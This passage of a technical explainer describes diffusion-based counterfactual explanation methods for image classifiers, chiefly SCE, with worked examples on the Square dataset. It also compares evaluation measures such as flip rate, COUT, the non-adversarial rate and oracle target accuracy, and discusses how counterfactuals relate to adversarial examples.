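These aims can conflict. If a classifier bases its decision on thirty faint cues, a faithful counterfactual has to change many of them, and a sparse one will exaggerate the importance of the few it changes. SCE favours sparse changes. It also does less well on the two practical items in Swartout and Moore's list, since the user needs a diffusion model and a surrogate before the search can begin.

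The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train the surrogate $\hat f$ to imitate $f$.
2. Start with a candidate $z$ that is a copy of the factual $x$.
3. Add noise to $z$, denoise it, and use the gradient of $\hat f$ to change $z$ slightly.
4. Undo any change that repeats an earlier counterfactual.
5. Restore the regions of the factual that need no change.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until $f(z)<\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold, and store $z$ as a counterfactual.
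7. Go back to step 2 for the next counterfactual, up to a total of $K$.
8. Cluster and rank the results.

Only steps 1 and 6 use the original classifier, and both need just its outputs. In principle, SCE should therefore work without access to the classifier's gradients, although Bender and colleagues tested it only on ordinary neural networks.

### Why a smoother classifier helps

Suppose images vary along a single line, with the factual at $t=0$. The classifier's score is $f(t)=1-0.2t$, except between $t=0.95$ and $t=1.05$, where it is lower by 1.2. At $t=1$ the score is $0.8-1.2=-0.4$, so the decision flips. By $t=1.1$ the score is back at 0.78. The decision changes permanently only at $t=5$.

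A search that stops at the first negative score can end in the dip and return an image that is very similar to the factual but doesn't explain how the classifier behaves in general. Such an image is an on-manifold adversarial example. A generator can't prevent it, because every point on the line is a natural image.

Now replace each score with the average over a window of width 1. The dip fills a tenth of the window around $t=1$, so the average there is

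$$0.8 - 1.2\times\frac{0.1}{1} = 0.68$$

The averaged score is clearly positive at the dip and still reaches zero at $t=5$, so averaging has almost removed the irregularity without moving the lasting boundary.

If the dip were shallower, with sloping sides and a depth of 0.5, the score at the bottom would be 0.3. The decision would not flip there, but a search with small steps would get stuck because the score rises in both directions. Bender and colleagues report that other methods get stuck in such dips, or on plateaus where the gradient gives no useful direction.

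The smoothing has to be strong enough for the search as well as for the decision. In the example with the deep dip, the averaged score rises from 0.59 to 0.69 between $t=1.45$ and $t=1.55$, as the dip passes out of the window. A search with very small steps would stall there. Averaging the result a second time over the same window solves this because the slope then stays negative, between −0.32 and −0.08. The score at $t=1$ is still about 0.68. But too much averaging would also erase narrow features that the classifier really uses.

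For images, Bender and colleagues describe the ideal as a smoothed gradient,

$$\vec g = (\nabla f) * k$$

where $*k$ stands for a weighted average over neighbouring images, with the weights given by $k$. This is the same as the gradient of the averaged classifier. Computing it directly would require evaluating the classifier on many neighbours at every step of the search. SCE instead trains the surrogate once and uses its gradient from then on.

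### Training the surrogate

A surrogate that matched the original classifier perfectly would have the same dips. Bender and colleagues therefore combine distillation with three techniques that discourage sharp local variation: adversarial training, MixUp and label smoothing.

Their preprint does not write out the combined objective. Zeid and Bender (2026), in *SCE-LITE-HQ*, do so for a later version of the method. With the expectation taken over the training data, it is

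$$\min_{\hat f}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\hat f(x)\,\|\,f(x)\bigr)+\lambda_1 L_{\text{MixUp}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{LS}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{Adv}}\Bigr]$$

The KL divergence is zero when both classifiers output the same probabilities, and it increases the more they disagree. The user chooses the three weights $\lambda$ according to how much accuracy of imitation they are willing to give up for smoothness. The original SCE may have weighted or combined these terms differently.

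MixUp trains the surrogate on blends of two images. For example, a blend of 70% of a "blond" photograph and 30% of a "not blond" one gets a target of 0.7 for "blond". The target changes linearly with the proportions, so training penalizes a surrogate whose output dips between the two photographs.

Label smoothing replaces a target of 1 with a slightly lower one, such as 0.95. No finite score gives a probability of exactly 1, so with the original target, training keeps pushing the scores of the two classes apart. With a target of 0.95, the best score is $\ln(0.95/0.05)\approx 2.9$, and any higher score increases the loss. This limits how steeply the score has to change between the classes.

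Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most disturbs the surrogate's prediction, then trains the surrogate to withstand that change. This is the most direct protection against dips, because the search would find a narrow dip near a training image. MixUp and label smoothing only make dips less likely.

The surrogate also has different activation functions, which a network applies to the output of each unit. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in the image can abruptly change the gradient. A unit with a negative input also passes no gradient back. LeakyReLU lets some gradient through by keeping a small slope for negative values. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^a)$, makes the slope change gradually.

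SCE combines the two, although Bender and colleagues do not give the formula. One function with both properties is

$$h(a)=\alpha a+(1-\alpha)\ln(1+e^a)$$

with a small positive $\alpha$. Its slope rises continuously from $\alpha$ to 1, so the gradient neither jumps nor disappears. Zeid and Bender otherwise give the surrogate the same architecture as the original classifier.

A good surrogate thus has to disagree with the original classifier in the dips and agree with it everywhere else. Agreement on ordinary test images is easy to measure and worth checking before the search begins. This check can't show whether the surrogate is smooth, but if the two classifiers disagree on ordinary images, the search will follow the wrong gradient.

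### Taking a step through the denoiser

At each step, SCE adds noise $\varepsilon$ to the candidate and passes it through the diffusion model's chain of denoising steps. Call the whole chain $D$. The surrogate classifies the clean result, and the gradient passes back through the chain to the candidate:

$$z \leftarrow z-\gamma\, J_D^\top\,\nabla\hat f\bigl(D(z+\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $J_D$ is the Jacobian of the chain. As in ACE, passing the gradient back through the denoiser removes most of the gradient for patterns that the denoiser would erase. At this point, SCE differs from ACE only in using the surrogate's gradient instead of the original classifier's.

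SCE also penalizes the sum of the absolute differences between the candidate and the factual. This penalty pulls every changed pixel back towards its original value with constant strength, however small the change. A pixel therefore changes only if the surrogate's gradient there is strong enough to overcome the pull.

### The lock and the repeated restoration

Bender and colleagues illustrate the remaining steps with a classifier that responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. An earlier counterfactual removed the bow tie, so the lock keeps it in place during the next search. The hat and the background could both change, but SCE removes only the hat to keep the change sparse.

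The lock works both on the pixels and in a latent space. In pixel space it uses RePaint, the filling-in technique that ACE also uses, to reset regions that an earlier counterfactual has changed. In latent space it allows only directions that differ from those of earlier counterfactuals. Bender and colleagues do not give the exact rule for this. The simplest rule would be to take the direction $u$ of an earlier change, scaled to length 1, and subtract the corresponding part of the new gradient $g$:

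$$g' = g-(g\cdot u)\,u$$

Locking only pixels would be too crude for many images. If one counterfactual adds a beard, resetting the lower half of the face in the next search would also prevent changes to the mouth. Locking latent directions can in principle rule out the beard and still let the mouth change, but only if beards and mouths correspond to different directions in the latent space, and this isn't guaranteed with any generator.

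Zeid and Bender describe a pixel lock in more detail for their later version. They compute the absolute difference between the factual and each earlier counterfactual, blur the differences slightly, and add them up. They then threshold the sum to get a mask, which stays fixed throughout the next search.

SCE also uses RePaint to restore regions that need no change, whether or not an earlier counterfactual changed them. Unlike ACE, it does this after every step, so the next gradient step starts from the restored image. The search therefore has to reach the boundary without the changes that RePaint removes.

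The mask for this can also change during the search. In Zeid and Bender's version, the algorithm compares the factual with the current denoised estimate at every step and restores the regions where they differ by less than a threshold.

### When the search stops

After each step, SCE evaluates the original classifier and stops if $f(z)<\tau$. With $\tau=0$, any flip is enough. This check is necessary because the surrogate only imitates the original classifier, so an image that flips the surrogate's decision might not flip the original's.

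But the check can also make the search stop in a dip. In the one-dimensional example, with steps of length 0.2 along the surrogate, the candidate reaches $t=1$ after five steps. The surrogate's score there is 0.68, but the original classifier's score is −0.4, so the search ends in the dip. With steps of 0.3, the candidate goes from 0.9 to 1.2, misses the dip and stops at 5.1.

A search along a line can't skip a dip that is wider than its steps. Image space has many more dimensions, so the search can go around a dip. The original classifier's gradient can pull a nearby candidate into the dip, whereas the surrogate's gradient hardly pulls it at all. Smoothing therefore makes the search less likely to end in a dip, but can't rule this out.

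A lower threshold helps if the dip is not too deep. With $\tau=-0.5$, the search would continue past the score of −0.4 to just beyond $t=7.5$, making a larger change than the flip requires. Another option is to require the surrogate to flip too. The search would then reject $t=1$ and accept a point just beyond $t=5$, but each step would need one more evaluation. The published algorithm does not include this requirement.

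### A worked case on the Square dataset

The Square dataset is useful for following the search because its toy images of a square on a background vary only in the square's position and the brightness of the square and background. The correct class depends on whether the square's brightness is above 0.5. In the training images, however, the background's brightness correlates with the square's. The background is easier to learn because it covers more pixels and doesn't move, so a classifier trained on these images uses it as a shortcut.

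Delzer and Bender built a version with 64-by-64-pixel images and added noise. In one variant, 98% of the dark squares are on bright backgrounds and 98% of the bright squares are on dark ones. The following example uses this arrangement, but with an invented classifier to keep the arithmetic short.

Let $s$ be the brightness of the square and $b$ that of the background. The classifier's score for "dark square" is

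$$f = 2b-s-0.5$$

The factual has a dark square with $s=0.3$ on a bright background with $b=0.7$, so its score is 0.6. We assume that the surrogate is identical to $f$, which has no dips here, and measure all changes in $s$ and $b$ rather than in pixels. With a step size of 0.03, each gradient step lowers $b$ by 0.06 and raises $s$ by 0.03.

Without restoration, the score would reach zero at $b=0.46$ and $s=0.42$. Both features would have changed, so a viewer could not tell which one mattered. Restoring the square at this point, as in ACE, would raise the score to 0.12 and undo the flip.

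Suppose instead that SCE restores every feature whose change is less than three quarters of the largest change. It resets the square after every step, while the background keeps getting darker. After five steps, $b$ is 0.40 and the score is exactly zero. The sixth step lowers $b$ to 0.34 and the score to −0.12, and the search stops. The result is a false counterfactual that reveals the shortcut, because it has the same dark square on a darker background and the classifier now gives the wrong answer.

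In the next search, the lock keeps the background at 0.7. Only the square can still affect the score, and it gets brighter by 0.03 per step. After 21 steps, $s$ is 0.93 and the score is −0.03. This time the image's actual class has changed, so the counterfactual is true. The two images together show that the classifier uses both features, whereas this one alone would suggest that it had learned the task properly.

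A third search would have only the position of the square left to change. The score doesn't depend on position, so the gradient is zero and the search fails. SCE can therefore produce only two distinct counterfactuals for this classifier. This is why the user also needs to set a maximum number of steps.

The restoration threshold can also prevent SCE from finding a counterfactual. Suppose the threshold were a fixed 0.05 instead of a share of the largest change. With the background locked, SCE would raise $s$ by 0.03 at each step and then reset it because the change is below the threshold, so the square would never get brighter. A user who sees no second counterfactual should therefore check the threshold against the step size before concluding that the classifier uses only one feature.

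Measuring changes in $s$ and $b$ rather than in pixels also matters. Suppose the square covers 8 by 8 pixels. Reaching the boundary by changing the background means changing 4,032 pixels by 0.3 each, a total of about 1,210. Reaching it by changing the square means changing 64 pixels by 0.6 each, a total of about 38. Changing the square therefore gives a much smaller pixel distance, even though the classifier responds twice as strongly to the background, so a method that minimizes pixel changes could easily miss the shortcut. Bender and colleagues designed the dataset to expose this bias, and they note that sparsity constraints can cause it. SCE's own penalty on pixel differences also favors changing the square.

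### Clustering and ranking the results

After generating counterfactuals for the whole dataset, SCE groups them by the kind of change they make. It represents each change as a direction in latent space and clusters these directions with a variant of $k$-means that compares angles instead of distances. Small and large changes in the same direction therefore belong in the same cluster, while opposite changes, such as darkening and brightening the background, belong in different ones.

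SCE next averages the direction vectors in each cluster and ranks the clusters by the length of the average. Each image's counterfactuals then appear in the order of their clusters. This helps people review many images, because changes of the same kind appear in the same place. The ordering requires counterfactuals for many images, so it offers little to someone who wants to explain only one.

The ranking is not a reliable order of importance, because it depends on how the changes are measured. In the invented case, the background changed by 0.36 and the square by 0.63, so the square would rank first. Measured in pixels, the background's change has a length of about 22.9 and the square's about 5, so the background would rank first. The most influential feature could also rank low, because a classifier that is very sensitive to a feature may need only a small change in it.

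### Cost and settings

For each factual, SCE needs up to $K\times T$ forward and backward passes through the diffusion model, where $T$ is the number of gradient steps per counterfactual. The restoration needs up to $K\times T$ more forward passes. Bender and colleagues generated one or two counterfactuals per factual because there are seldom more than two distinct ones to find.

Each pass contains several denoising steps. With the settings that Jeanneret and colleagues chose for ACE on CelebA (5 denoising steps and 50 gradient steps), SCE would need up to 500 denoising steps forwards and 500 backwards for two counterfactuals, plus about 500 forwards for the restoration. It often needs fewer because it stops as soon as the decision flips, whereas ACE typically runs for a fixed number of steps. Bender and colleagues also report that the search converges faster with the smoother gradients.

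The user has to train the surrogate only once per classifier. This adds little time per image when explaining thousands of images, but for a single image, the training could take longer than the search itself. If the classifier is retrained, it needs a new surrogate. The user can keep the same diffusion model because it depends only on the data.

The preprint gives no values for the step size, the decision threshold or the noise level. Anyone reproducing the results can check for these values in the journal version in *Pattern Recognition* and in the code that Bender and colleagues released with their Clever Hans paper, which implements several counterfactual methods. Users will have to tune the settings for a new dataset anyway, and a few dozen images should be enough to notice most of the problems below.

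| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing of the surrogate | the search follows local irregularities | the surrogate loses features that the classifier uses |
| Noise before denoising | adversarial patterns survive | unrelated parts of the image change |
| Step size $\gamma$ | restoration may undo every step | the candidate goes far past the boundary |
| Penalty on pixel differences | many small changes remain | the candidate stays at the factual, or only small features change |
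| Restoration threshold | several features change together | nothing can change |
| Distance of $\tau$ below zero | shallow dips end the search | the change is larger than necessary |
| Number of counterfactuals $K$ | a shortcut may stay hidden | the last searches fail |

### The influence of the surrogate

SCE takes its gradient from the surrogate, so the surrogate and not the original classifier determines which feature changes. Farid and colleagues similarly criticized DVCE because its counterfactuals partly reflect its additional robust classifier. This objection is weaker for SCE, because its surrogate is trained on the original classifier's outputs. But two classifiers can agree on nearly all training images and still rely on different features.

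This could easily happen on the Square dataset. Delzer and Bender trained on 800 images, and only 16 of them broke the correlation between the square and the background. If the surrogate is trained on the same images, those 16 contain almost all the information about how the original classifier weighs the two features. A surrogate that used only the background could match the classifier's decisions on most of the others. MixUp adds little, because a blend of two typical images usually preserves the correlation.

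One remedy would be to train the surrogate on more varied images. The original classifier provides the targets, so nobody has to label the images. For the Square dataset, one could generate every combination of square and background. This is harder for photographs, but a diffusion model could supply additional images, and earlier counterfactuals could supply unusual combinations.

Adversarial training introduces another bias by teaching the surrogate to ignore small changes. If the original classifier relies on a fine texture or another faint pattern that really does predict the class, SCE would tend to change something coarser instead. The result might be easier to understand, but it would leave out part of what the classifier uses.

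The final check on $f$ partly addresses the objection, because SCE returns only counterfactuals that change the output of $f$. If the surrogate leads the search to a feature that the original classifier ignores, changing that feature will not flip the original decision, so the attempt normally fails and lowers the flip rate instead of producing a misleading explanation.

A counterfactual can pass the check even if the search didn't choose the most important feature. Suppose the surrogate in the worked case had its weights swapped, so that it responded twice as strongly to the square as to the background. SCE would brighten the square first. After 11 steps, $s$ would be 0.96 and the original score −0.06, so the counterfactual would pass. A person who saw only this image would conclude that the classifier relies on the square, even though the background has twice the influence.

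Locking the square would correct the mistake here. The next search would darken the background, and the original decision would flip again after another 11 steps. The user would end up with the same two features in the opposite order. This is a good reason to ask for two counterfactuals even if the first looks convincing.

However, the lock would not help if the surrogate ignored the background completely. The second search would have no gradient to follow, and it would fail just as it would if the classifier used only the square. The final check evaluates only the images that the search produces, so it can't reveal a feature that the search never tried changing. Repeating the search with a second surrogate, trained from a different random start, may reveal the missed feature, but if both surrogates learned from the same correlated images, they may well ignore the same feature.

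## Testing whether the decision has really changed

SCE stores an image as soon as the original classifier's score falls below the threshold. This shows only that one set of trained weights gives a different output for this image. The same network trained from another random start might still assign it the original class, and a person might see no difference between it and the factual image. Stricter tests measure how the score changes, or use a second model or a person to judge the image.

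### Flip rate and margin

Written as a formula, the flip rate is

$$\text{FR}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

With 150 flips in 200 attempts, it is 75%. Tables often list this number as "validity".

With more than two classes, a test can count any change of class as a success, or only a change to the target class. In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) made counterfactuals for several ImageNet classifiers, including SimCLR, which learned its features without labels. Practically none of the counterfactuals for SimCLR kept their original class, but only 45% reached the target. Almost all the rest ended up in a third class. Farid and colleagues count only the images that reach the target, which is the better rule when an explanation is meant to show what separates two particular classes.

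The flip rate also counts images that have only just crossed the decision boundary. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of −0.02 gives the new class a probability of 50.5%, while a score of −3 gives it 95%. Luu, Le and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) requires it to change the decision "with high confidence".

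Suppose a photograph has 49,152 values between 0 and 1, and the score has a slope of 0.01, up or down, for each of them. Saving the photograph as an ordinary image file rounds every value by up to 0.002. The rounding errors mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by about 0.0025, and even a margin of 0.02 would survive. If all the errors pushed the score in the wrong direction, they could move it by up to 0.96. Recomputing the score from the saved file is worthwhile because that is the picture people will see.

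A margin gives much less protection against a deliberate pattern. Changing every pixel value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers this classifier's score reduces the score by 4.9. A photograph that scored 2 would then score −2.9, which is about 95% confidence in the new class, and the change would be barely visible. A large margin therefore rules out accidental changes of class near the boundary, but not adversarial examples.

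### Following the scores while the change goes in

*Counterfactual Transition* (COUT), which Khorram and Fuxin introduced in 2022, uses the whole path from the factual to the counterfactual. Farid and colleagues describe the procedure. One ranks the pixels by how much they changed, then copies them from the counterfactual into the factual in batches, starting with the largest changes. After each of the $T$ batches, one records the probability $p$ of the original class $y$ and the target class $y'$. The average height of each curve is

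$$\text{AUPC}(c)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{p_c(x^{(t)})+p_c(x^{(t+1)})}{2}$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the factual and $x^{(T)}$ the counterfactual. The score is the difference between the two averages:

$$\text{COUT}=\text{AUPC}(y')-\text{AUPC}(y)$$

It lies between −1 and 1, and a high value means that a small part of the change was enough to flip the decision.

Suppose there are two classes and four batches. In one counterfactual, the probability of the target class rises from 0.1 to 0.7 with the first batch and to 0.9 with the second, then stays there. Its average is 0.75 and the other class averages 0.25, so COUT is 0.5. In another counterfactual, the probability starts at 0.1 and is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 after the four batches. Its average is 0.275 and COUT is −0.45. Both counterfactuals count equally towards the flip rate because both end at 0.9.

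A method can flip most images and still have a low COUT. Between zebras and sorrel horses, Farid and colleagues' method, LDCE, flipped 88% of the images but had a COUT of −0.06. ACE with squared distances flipped 81% and had a COUT of −0.25. Between cheetahs and cougars, LDCE flipped every image and had a COUT of 0.51. The choice of animals probably explains much of the difference between the two pairs, because a zebra that has lost half its stripes still looks like a zebra. A low COUT can simply mean that the two classes differ all over the body.

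COUT can also penalize a correct explanation. In the worked case on the Square dataset, SCE exposed the shortcut by darkening the whole background until the score fell from 0.6 to −0.12. All background pixels changed equally, so the score falls linearly as one inserts them and crosses zero only after five sixths of them are in. With logistic probabilities, COUT is about −0.12. It would rise if the search went farther past the boundary, so COUT partly measures the margin again.

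COUT also offers little protection against adversarial examples. Freiesleben mentions a well-known sticker that makes image classifiers report a toaster. Such a sticker covers few pixels and has a strong effect, so it should get an excellent COUT score. The half-finished images are another weakness, because a face with scattered pixels from another face lies off the data manifold, where the classifier's output is unreliable.

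### Natural-looking images can still be adversarial

All these measurements come from the classifier being explained. This matters more because a generator can't keep every adversarial example out of the search. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) showed that some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold.

They began with ordinary adversarial examples. To know the manifold exactly, they made their own dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with each letter randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They attacked a classifier in pixel space and looked for the natural image nearest to each result, keeping the letter and font fixed. This was almost always the original image. The attacks had left the manifold nearly at a right angle, which is the kind of change a generator can filter out.

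They then confined the attack to the manifold. An encoder turned an image $x$ into a code $z$, and the attack looked for the small change $\zeta$ to the code that most increased the classifier's loss $L$ for the correct class $y$:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\bigl(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\zeta_i|\le 0.3 \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\text{dec}$ is the decoder. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class in the real datasets. A decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s, so a change in the classifier's decision is an error rather than a real change of class.

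They found such images for their letters, handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and CelebA faces, including an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. These images were considerably harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The evidence is weaker for the real datasets, where the manifold was only an approximation. One decoded "A" was visibly irregular, and the quality of the generator clearly limited the faces.

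Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalization errors, meaning images that could have appeared in a test set and that the classifier would have got wrong. Training on them improved accuracy. Such an image can therefore help an engineer find the classifier's mistakes, but it can still mislead as an explanation, because the missing collar may affect the classifier's decision only for this one pullover.

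### The non-adversarial rate

If a flip depends on an irregularity in one set of weights, a model with other weights may not share it. Bender and colleagues use this to test counterfactuals. They distil a new model from $f$, starting from a different random seed, and count how many of the flipped counterfactuals also flip the copy:

$$\text{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{both flipped}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}$$

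If the copy also changes its decision for 120 of the 150 images above, the *non-adversarial rate* (NA) is 80%. NA ignores failed attempts, so a method can get a perfect score by flipping only a few easy images. ACE's NA of 100% on the Square dataset, for example, comes from the 3.4% of images that it flipped. Multiplying NA by the flip rate gives the share of all attempts that changed both models' decisions, which is 60% in the invented case.

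The measure does respond to adversarial examples. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE, its NA on the Square dataset fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. But a high NA doesn't rule them out, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Stutz and colleagues note that attackers without access to a classifier's gradients use this. They can train a copy on the classifier's outputs, attack the copy, and use the resulting images against the original. Distillation produces the copy for NA in much the same way, so an adversarial pattern that transfers to this copy will pass the test.

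NA can also reject good counterfactuals. Suppose the copy's score equals the score of $f$ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A counterfactual that scores −0.1 on $f$ will then flip the copy's decision only 58% of the time, while one that scores −1 will flip it 98% of the time. A method that stops just past the boundary will therefore look more adversarial than one that overshoots, even if both change exactly the same feature. A fair comparison of methods should use counterfactuals with similar scores on $f$.

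### Does the non-adversarial rate favour SCE?

SCE searches along the gradient of a model distilled from $f$, whereas ACE, DiME and FastDiME follow the gradient of $f$ itself. NA then scores the counterfactuals with another model distilled from $f$. If distillation changes a classifier in some systematic way, both distilled models will share that change even if their random seeds differ, and SCE's counterfactuals will also fit the second model because the search fitted them to the first.

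A small example shows how this could happen. Let $u$ be the change in a coarse feature, such as the shape of the mouth, and $v$ the change in a fine texture. The original classifier weights both equally, with $f=1-u-v$. Both distilled models have lost most of their sensitivity to the texture and give the score $1-u-0.2v$. Every search continues until $f=-0.2$.

A search that follows $f$ changes both features by 0.6. The copy's score is then $1-0.6-0.12=0.28$, so its prediction doesn't flip and NA counts the image as adversarial. A search that follows the surrogate changes $u$ by 1 and $v$ by 0.2. The copy's score is then $1-1-0.04=-0.04$, so its prediction flips and the image passes. The two images have the same margin on $f$.

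NA gives the same result whether the texture is a meaningless quirk of $f$ or a real pattern that $f$ uses. Rejecting the first image is correct only if the texture is a quirk. If it is a real pattern, the first image describes the classifier better, because it changes the two features in the proportion in which $f$ uses them.

The objection has limits, because SCE also checks every image on $f$, and ACE got a higher NA than SCE on ordinary smile photographs without using a distilled model. So searching on a surrogate doesn't guarantee a higher NA. But Bender and colleagues report no scores from a test model built in another way, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

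The bias would be strongest if the copy had the same smoothing as the surrogate, but Bender and colleagues describe the copy only as a new distilled model with a different seed. A fairer test would use several copies, preferably with different architectures, distilled on images the surrogate has not seen and without adversarial training, MixUp or label smoothing. One could also add networks trained from scratch on the original labels with the same recipe as $f$, since $f$ is the only similar network that any method in the comparison has searched on. These networks might slightly favour ACE and DiME, so it would be useful to report results for both kinds. If SCE leads on both, the objection would be much weaker.

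Another option is to let ACE search on SCE's surrogate too, so that both methods get the same advantage, if any, from searching on a distilled model.

### A committee of separately trained classifiers

Väth and colleagues use classifiers with no connection to $f$ except the training data. They call these *oracles*, because they stand in for a human expert. Their main measure, oracle target accuracy, is the share of all generated images that an oracle $f_o$ assigns to the target class $y'$:

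$$\text{OTA}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{total}}}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\bigl[f_o(x')=y'\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If an oracle classifies 80 of 200 images as the target class, OTA is 40%. An earlier measure counts how often the oracle and $f$ predict the same class, whichever it is. Väth and colleagues reject it because it also counts cases where the method has failed and both still predict the original class.

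The experiment covered six trained ImageNet classifiers and one network with random weights. It used 50 photographs from each of six classes, such as cheetah and mashed potato, and generated a counterfactual of each photograph for each of 11 target classes. This was repeated for four variants of the method, with and without each of two DVCE components, which gave 13,200 images per classifier and 92,400 in all. One of these components is an adversarially robust helper classifier, whose gradient DVCE adds to the search.

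The results below are for the target class closest in meaning to each original class, such as leopard for cheetah. Ranges run from the strictest oracle to the most lenient, and all figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Reaches target according to $f$, with helper | According to the oracles | According to $f$, without helper | According to the oracles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 84 | 65–76 |
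| AlexNet | 99 | 32–43 | 98 | 3–10 |
| UNet encoder | 99 | 36–57 | 95 | 5–30 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 83 | 1–20 |
| Swin | 90 | 30–64 | 71 | 1–28 |
| SimCLR | 45 | 7–20 | 57 | 1–3 |
| Random weights | 0 | 14–23 | 0 | 0–4 |

Without the helper, AlexNet assigned 98% of the images to the target class, but no oracle agreed on more than 10% of them. These images all came from a diffusion model, so Stutz and colleagues' warning also seems to hold for better generators and larger photographs. ConvNeXt's images were the most realistic of the group as measured by FID, but they had also changed relatively little, which keeps FID low.

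The robust ResNet-50 is the exception. The counterfactuals generated for it also changed the other classifiers' decisions about 70% of the time, presumably because faint patterns are less likely to change its decision, so the search has to make visible changes.

The last row shows a flaw in OTA. The untrained network has learned nothing about leopards, but the oracles still recognized the target class in up to 23% of the images generated for it. The helper had put the leopards there, and nearly all of them disappeared without it. Farid and colleagues found why the helper has so much influence. The angle between its gradient and the explained classifier's was more than 60 degrees for about 98% of the gradients they compared, so DVCE almost always mixed in the helper's direction. Luu and colleagues object to robust helpers for the same reason. A high OTA can therefore show that the picture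 contains the target object without showing that the explained classifier helped put it there. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that $f$ doesn't assign to the target, which would have removed all the images generated for the untrained network.

OTA also depends on the oracles' accuracy. The robust ResNet-50 classifies only 57.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and AlexNet 63.3%, so they would often reject a real leopard. Running the oracles on real photographs of the target class gives a realistic upper limit for OTA, and a counterfactual method that comes close to it has done as well as this test can show.

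The choice of target class also affects how many counterfactuals the oracles accept. For the robust ResNet-50, the share they accepted was 21 to 24 percentage points lower with the ten less similar targets, such as a volcano for a cheetah. Two methods are therefore comparable only if they are tested on the same transitions between classes.

Väth and colleagues attribute the low scores to the classifiers rather than the counterfactual method. They think most of the classifiers rely on features that don't define the class, and that users should trust these classifiers less. They may be right, but this can't be confirmed from the scores alone, because an oracle rejects an image with invisible noise in the same way as an image with a changed shortcut.

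### Human judgement

An oracle is a faster substitute for a person who knows the classes. Väth and colleagues consider expert judgement crucial but subjective, and too slow for large collections of images. They also warn that papers often show hand-picked examples, so the images an expert judges should be a random sample that includes the failures.

Experts who see the factual next to the counterfactual will look for the intended change and may find it, so it is better to show them each counterfactual alone, without the classifier's output, and ask which class it belongs to. Mixing in unaltered photographs shows how often the experts agree with the correct labels. They should also be able to answer "neither", because a blurred cross between a smile and a frown doesn't belong to either class.

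Suppose experts assign 28 of 40 counterfactuals, or 70%, to the target class. With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 84%. Reliably distinguishing two methods that differ by ten percentage points would require several hundred images for each.

This test can miss invisible changes. For example, a counterfactual might contain both a real smile and an invisible pattern, and if the pattern caused the flip, the expert would accept the image for the wrong reason. NA can help here because the pattern might not affect the copy. But a person can describe what has changed, which is information that no score provides, and people who label counterfactuals can also provide the data for repairing a classifier.

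### Do counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind?

Many tests are needed to distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples, partly because both solve the same optimization problem of changing the classifier's output with a small change to the input. Some researchers have concluded that counterfactual explanations are adversarial examples.

The philosophical account behind counterfactual explanations partly supports counting adversarial examples as explanations. According to Lewis and Stalnaker, "if $S$ were the case, $Q$ would be the case" is true if $Q$ holds in the closest possible world in which $S$ holds. Let $S$ be "these pixels had these slightly different values" and $Q$ be "the classifier would have said 'not blond'". For an adversarial example, this statement is true and even describes a causal dependence of the output on the pixels. Lewis himself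 admitted that similarity between worlds was the weak spot of his theory, so it is hard to rule out the adversarial example by calling its world remote.

Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations by arguing that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. He adds that an attacker, unlike someone who wants an explanation, can accept a larger change than necessary. In his example of an attack, a loan applicant fools the system into approving her loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has.

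This separates the two concepts, but a single input can satisfy both definitions if it is the closest one with a different output and is also misclassified. The pets example is also useful to an engineer, who can learn from it that the system uses the number of pets. Whether it is an attack or an explanation depends on who uses it and for what.

Other researchers count a change as an explanation if a person can understand it. Farid and colleagues use this criterion, as do Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*. Both criteria rule out invisible noise, but only the second counts the faded watermark as an explanation.

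Both criteria for calling an image adversarial depend on something outside the classifier, either the correct label or whether people can see the change. A test that uses only the outputs of $f$, such as flip rate or COUT, therefore can't determine whether an image is adversarial. Testing on a copy of $f$ also checks robustness, but it still doesn't provide the correct label.

### What each second model measures

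For the smile classifier that relies on a watermark, a counterfactual might fade the watermark while the person keeps smiling. It is a false counterfactual because the smile hasn't changed, but it correctly explains what the classifier relies on.

A distilled copy is trained to reproduce the outputs of $f$, so it should inherit the watermark shortcut and change its decision too. The copy therefore tests whether the decision is robust. But like SCE's surrogate, it can miss a shortcut if nearly all its training images share the same correlation. The test would then reject the counterfactual that exposes the fault in $f$.

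A human expert can test whether the real class has changed, and so can a model trained on unbiased data. If smiling people have bold and faint watermarks equally often in that data, the watermark doesn't help the model classify smiles. The model still classifies the person as smiling, so the counterfactual fails the test. Bender and colleagues trained a model of this kind for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images. In the explained classifier's data, all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. They trained the second model on the full dataset, which lacks this correlation, but used it to measure which features had changed, not to test the flips.

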